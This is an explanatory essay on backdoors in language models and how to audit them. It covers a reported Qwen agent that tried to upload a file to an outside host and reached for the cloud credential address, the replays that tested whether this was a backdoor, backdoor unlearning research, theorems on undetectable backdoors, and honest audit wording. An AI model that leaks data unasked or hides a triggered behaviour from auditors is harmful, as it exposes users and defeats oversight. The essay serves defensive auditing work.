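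Cohere's researchers gave the model the beginning of its own command and had it write the rest, hundreds of times. The Next Web's *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026) reports that 23% to 36% of the completions used the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When the researchers added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. These effects are large, but the researchers measured them with the model already partway through a network command.

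Three days later, the security company Check Point published its own replays in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, explains that Check Point cut off the recorded command between the test string and the destination, then had the model complete it 64 times. The completions contained 52 different hosts, some of them invalid or apparently local, so no single host can have appeared more than 13 times. A backdoor built to send data to one fixed server should have produced that server far more often, so the result is good evidence against this simplest kind of backdoor.

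Check Point also restarted the model from an earlier point and swapped the order of two download tools, curl and wget, in a check of what was installed. This changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl. The model was evidently sensitive to small details of the context, as one might expect from a habit picked up in training, but this sensitivity does not amount to a trigger.

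As Check Point acknowledges, the replays could not show how often a fresh task leads to an unrequested upload, because they all began after the model had started to use a tool. They also could not rule out a backdoor that varies its destination, or one whose trigger was missing from the recorded context. Nor did they provide evidence about who, if anyone, wanted the behaviour.

The case for a backdoor is weak by the usual requirements. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that Cohere released only one trace, nobody has identified a trigger, and no results have been published for other models under the same conditions. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training, for example from records of agents working on Alibaba's own systems. A leftover seems more likely, since a model trained on such records would naturally reproduce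 Alibaba addresses. The Next Web mentions two earlier reports of Qwen3.8 models or agents producing Alibaba storage links or fetching Alibaba addresses unasked. These reports make it more plausible that the behaviour recurs, but they fit both explanations.

Other facts leave the question open. When Franzen's publication queried the storage location, the response was that it did not exist, though it may have existed at the time of the test. Cohere competes with Alibaba for customers, which is a reason to want independent replication but doesn't make the trace false. The model tried to upload a file, whereas the rule concerned downloading and running a script. This counts against the view of some critics that the model was trying out the activity it had to detect.

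Alibaba could probably resolve much of this by searching its training data for the storage address and for similar uploads. An outsider with the weights could run the original task several hundred thousand times on this model and on others with similar abilities. A decision about use doesn't have to wait for either step. Wes recommends withholding broad autonomous authority from the model until someone has investigated, arguing that an unsafe action justifies restrictions even without proof of a backdoor. This seems right, because an agent with network access can also leak data by accident.

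### Retrain, remove or withhold

If an auditor confirms a backdoor before release, the developer can retrain from a checkpoint that predates it, try to remove it from the finished model, or not release the model. Retraining is the most dependable repair when the developer knows how the backdoor got in. If someone edited the weights after training, restoring a copy saved before the edit is enough and takes almost no time.

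Retraining on filtered data works only if the filter removes nearly all the poison. In the hospital example, the program that looked for security flaws would have flagged only about 120 of the 600 poisoned conversations. Deleting those would leave 480, which may well be enough to teach the behaviour again. Dropping the supplier's whole file of 20,000 conversations loses a tenth of the data but is much safer. If the backdoor was already in the public model the company built on, retraining doesn't help and the company needs a different base model.

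Removing the backdoor is attractive when retraining would take months. If the developer knows the trigger, it can train the model on triggered prompts with normal answers, then test whether the trigger still works. But adversarial training sometimes taught the *Sleeper Agents* models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the test has to include the exact trigger as well as variants of it. If 300 new triggered prompts produce no payload, the remaining attack success rate is probably below 1% for similar prompts.

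Removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger is harder, but researchers made progress in 2026. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether training away one backdoor weakens others. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters each, and eight kinds of backdoor. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The payloads switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, put it in upper or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

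To remove one backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary web texts, leaving the rest of each text unchanged, and trained the model on the set so that it learned to ignore the trigger. After 20 training steps on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting did not cause the effect.

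The two fixed-sentence payloads were an exception. Training away the other backdoors hardly affected them, and their average attack success rate stayed near 100%. This is less worrying because searches such as BAIT find fixed sentences most easily. An auditor could search for fixed payloads and use this sort of unlearning against the backdoors that the search is likely to miss.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that removal transfers when two backdoors need similar changes to the model. For each component ℓ of the network, they measured how far removing backdoor i moves the activations on a set of prompts, and called the average dᵢ,ℓ. They then compared two removals by adding up the differences:

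distance between i and j = Σₗ |dᵢ,ₗ − dⱼ,ₗ|.

A small distance means the two removals changed the same parts of the model by about the same amount. The researchers measured the distance on prompts containing the trigger of the backdoor they hoped to suppress. An auditor who doesn't know that trigger can't calculate the distance, so can't tell whether the removal has reached the unknown backdoor.

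As a defence, Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant some backdoors of their own and train them away, hoping that this will also remove an attacker's. Huang and colleagues did something similar in the 115 experiments described earlier and removed nearly all of the original backdoors. Both results are encouraging, but the triggers in Bouger and colleagues' study all had the same form, and their Qwen and Llama models learned all eight backdoors in the same way. These similarities may have made the backdoors easier to remove together. We can conclude little from either study about secret loyalties.

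Changing the activations while the model runs would be a quicker repair than more training, but Harabor and colleagues' November test on 16 models suggests that it doesn't work without the trigger. Steering along a generic direction did no better than steering along random ones. A generic probe may therefore be useful for raising an alarm but not for repairing the model.

A developer that cleans a model as a precaution, without having found a trigger, may well have lowered the risk. But it has no measurement showing this, so it should not report the model as repaired.

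Withholding release is the right choice when nobody knows how the backdoor got in. Whoever planted it had access at least once and may have planted others, so a second backdoor is much more likely than it seemed before the audit. A narrower release is sometimes a reasonable compromise. Cornelißen notes that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next can't upload anything when it runs as a chat model without a shell or network access. Restricting tools this way limits payloads that act through those tools, but not insecure code or slanted advice, which do harm when people rely on them.

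### What a clean result supports

A clean result makes it less likely that the model has a backdoor of the kinds the audit could have found. How much less likely depends on the measured miss rate. A clean result can't show that the model has no backdoor, both because present methods are limited and for a mathematical reason.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a company that hires a dishonest contractor to train a classifier. Their first theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that no efficient attacker can forge. Most cryptographers accept this assumption. Under it, the contractor can turn any classifier into a backdoored version with a secret key. Whoever holds the key can change the classification of any input by altering the input slightly. Everyone else faces the following limit.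 Let D be any efficient test that sends inputs to a model, reads the answers, and outputs 1 if it judges the model backdoored. Then

|P(D outputs 1 | backdoored model) − P(D outputs 1 | clean model)| ≤ negl(λ),

where λ is the length of the key and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. In practice, the test does no better than guessing. A tester can't even find one input on which the two models give different answers.

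This theorem concerns black-box access. It is about classifiers, but the same reasoning extends to models that output text, so no amount of behavioural testing can guarantee that a language model is clean. The theorem sets no such limit for an auditor who can read the weights, and who might notice the added machinery by comparing the model with the published design or with a reference model.

The second theorem covers white-box access, but only for much simpler models. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, in which one layer of weights is random and fixed and the model learns only how to combine that layer's outputs. The contractor tampers with the random numbers and trains honestly on clean data. Even someone with all the weights and the training data then can't efficiently distinguish the result from a clean model, assuming that a lattice problem called continuous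 learning with errors is hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, under a different assumption.

The second theorem doesn't cover transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because they have many layers and learn nearly all of their weights. Such backdoors may still be possible in language models. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) reports backdoors in transformers that defenders could not trigger even with access to the weights, though defenders might still notice that something is wrong with such a model. The theorems also don't show that the backdoors in ordinary poisoning experiments are undetectable, and detectors have found many of them.

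The attack in the second theorem requires the contractor to choose the random numbers. A company that chose them itself, kept the training logs and repeated parts of the run could rule out that attack without having to detect anything in the weights. It therefore helps to control how a model is made as well as to examine the finished product.

### An honest audit statement

An auditor who barely looked could truthfully report that "the audit found no backdoors", so the reader also needs to know what access the auditor had, what they looked for, how often the same methods miss a planted backdoor, and what they left out. The following wording describes an imaginary audit of a coding assistant, using the results for the 20 planted backdoors from the earlier example.

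> The auditor examined the model files whose hashes appear below, with access to the weights, all the fine-tuning data and the public base model, but not the base model's training data. The auditor looked for insecure code, destructive commands and advice slanted towards any of 40 named organisations. The triggers covered were phrases that the model leaked or that stood out in the fine-tuning data, current years from 2026 to 2036, and a list of 500 subjects, all in English. The auditor did not confirm any backdoor. In a blind test of the same methods on 20 copies of the model with planted backdoors, the auditor caught all ten triggered by fixed phrases and eight of the ten triggered by subjects, a miss rate of 10% (95% interval 3% to 30%). The auditor wrongly flagged none of 20 clean controls, so the false-alarm rate is probably below 14%. The audit did not test for loyalty to anyone outside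 the 40 organisations, conditions that build up over a long conversation, prompts in other languages, or quantised versions of the model. The comparison with the base model could have missed a backdoor already present in it. These results do not apply to any later version of the files.

Companies will most want to shorten the last paragraph. A customer who plans to run a quantised version of the model in German needs that paragraph more than the miss rate, because the audit hardly applies to that use. The breakdown of the miss rate by trigger type should also stay in, because both misses came from the harder type of trigger.

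An attacker can also learn what to avoid from a detailed list of what an auditor tested. The auditor can describe the types of trigger in the public statement and keep the names and subjects confidential, as long as someone independent has seen the full list. The auditor should also report unexplained alarms there. For example, if two of 30 leads could not be explained, the statement should include those two and the tests that failed to confirm them.

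### What developers and official bodies ask for

Leading developers publish parts of such a statement. Anthropic's system cards describe the automated audits it runs on each model, and the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 estimates how often recognising a test affected the model's choices. Anthropic's blind trial on models trained to sabotage the company comes closest to measuring a miss rate, but it included only three such models. Even if an audit caught all three, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be about 63%, since (1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05.

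OpenAI says more about limits. For example, it added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and stated a floor of one event in 200,000 messages for its replays of past conversations. The floor is useful because it shows readers that a rarer trigger could have escaped. These audits look mainly for misbehaviour that arose in training without anyone planting it, so their figures don't give a miss rate for deliberate backdoors.

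Developers increasingly put audit results into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A backdoor audit can support a claim such as "the audit would probably have caught an attacker who poisoned the fine-tuning data with a fixed phrase", but not the broader claim that the model will behave the same way on all inputs. A safety case that needs the broader claim has to rest on other protections, such as limits on what the model can do.

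Official guidance concentrates on the supply chain. *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published in May 2025, advises organisations to track where their data came from, check its integrity with hashes, and use digital signatures. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act goes further for systems the Act classes as high-risk. It requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that poison training data or tamper with pre-trained components. The article sets no detection rate and doesn't require tests with planted backdoors, so a developer could meet its wording with either a data filter or a full audit.
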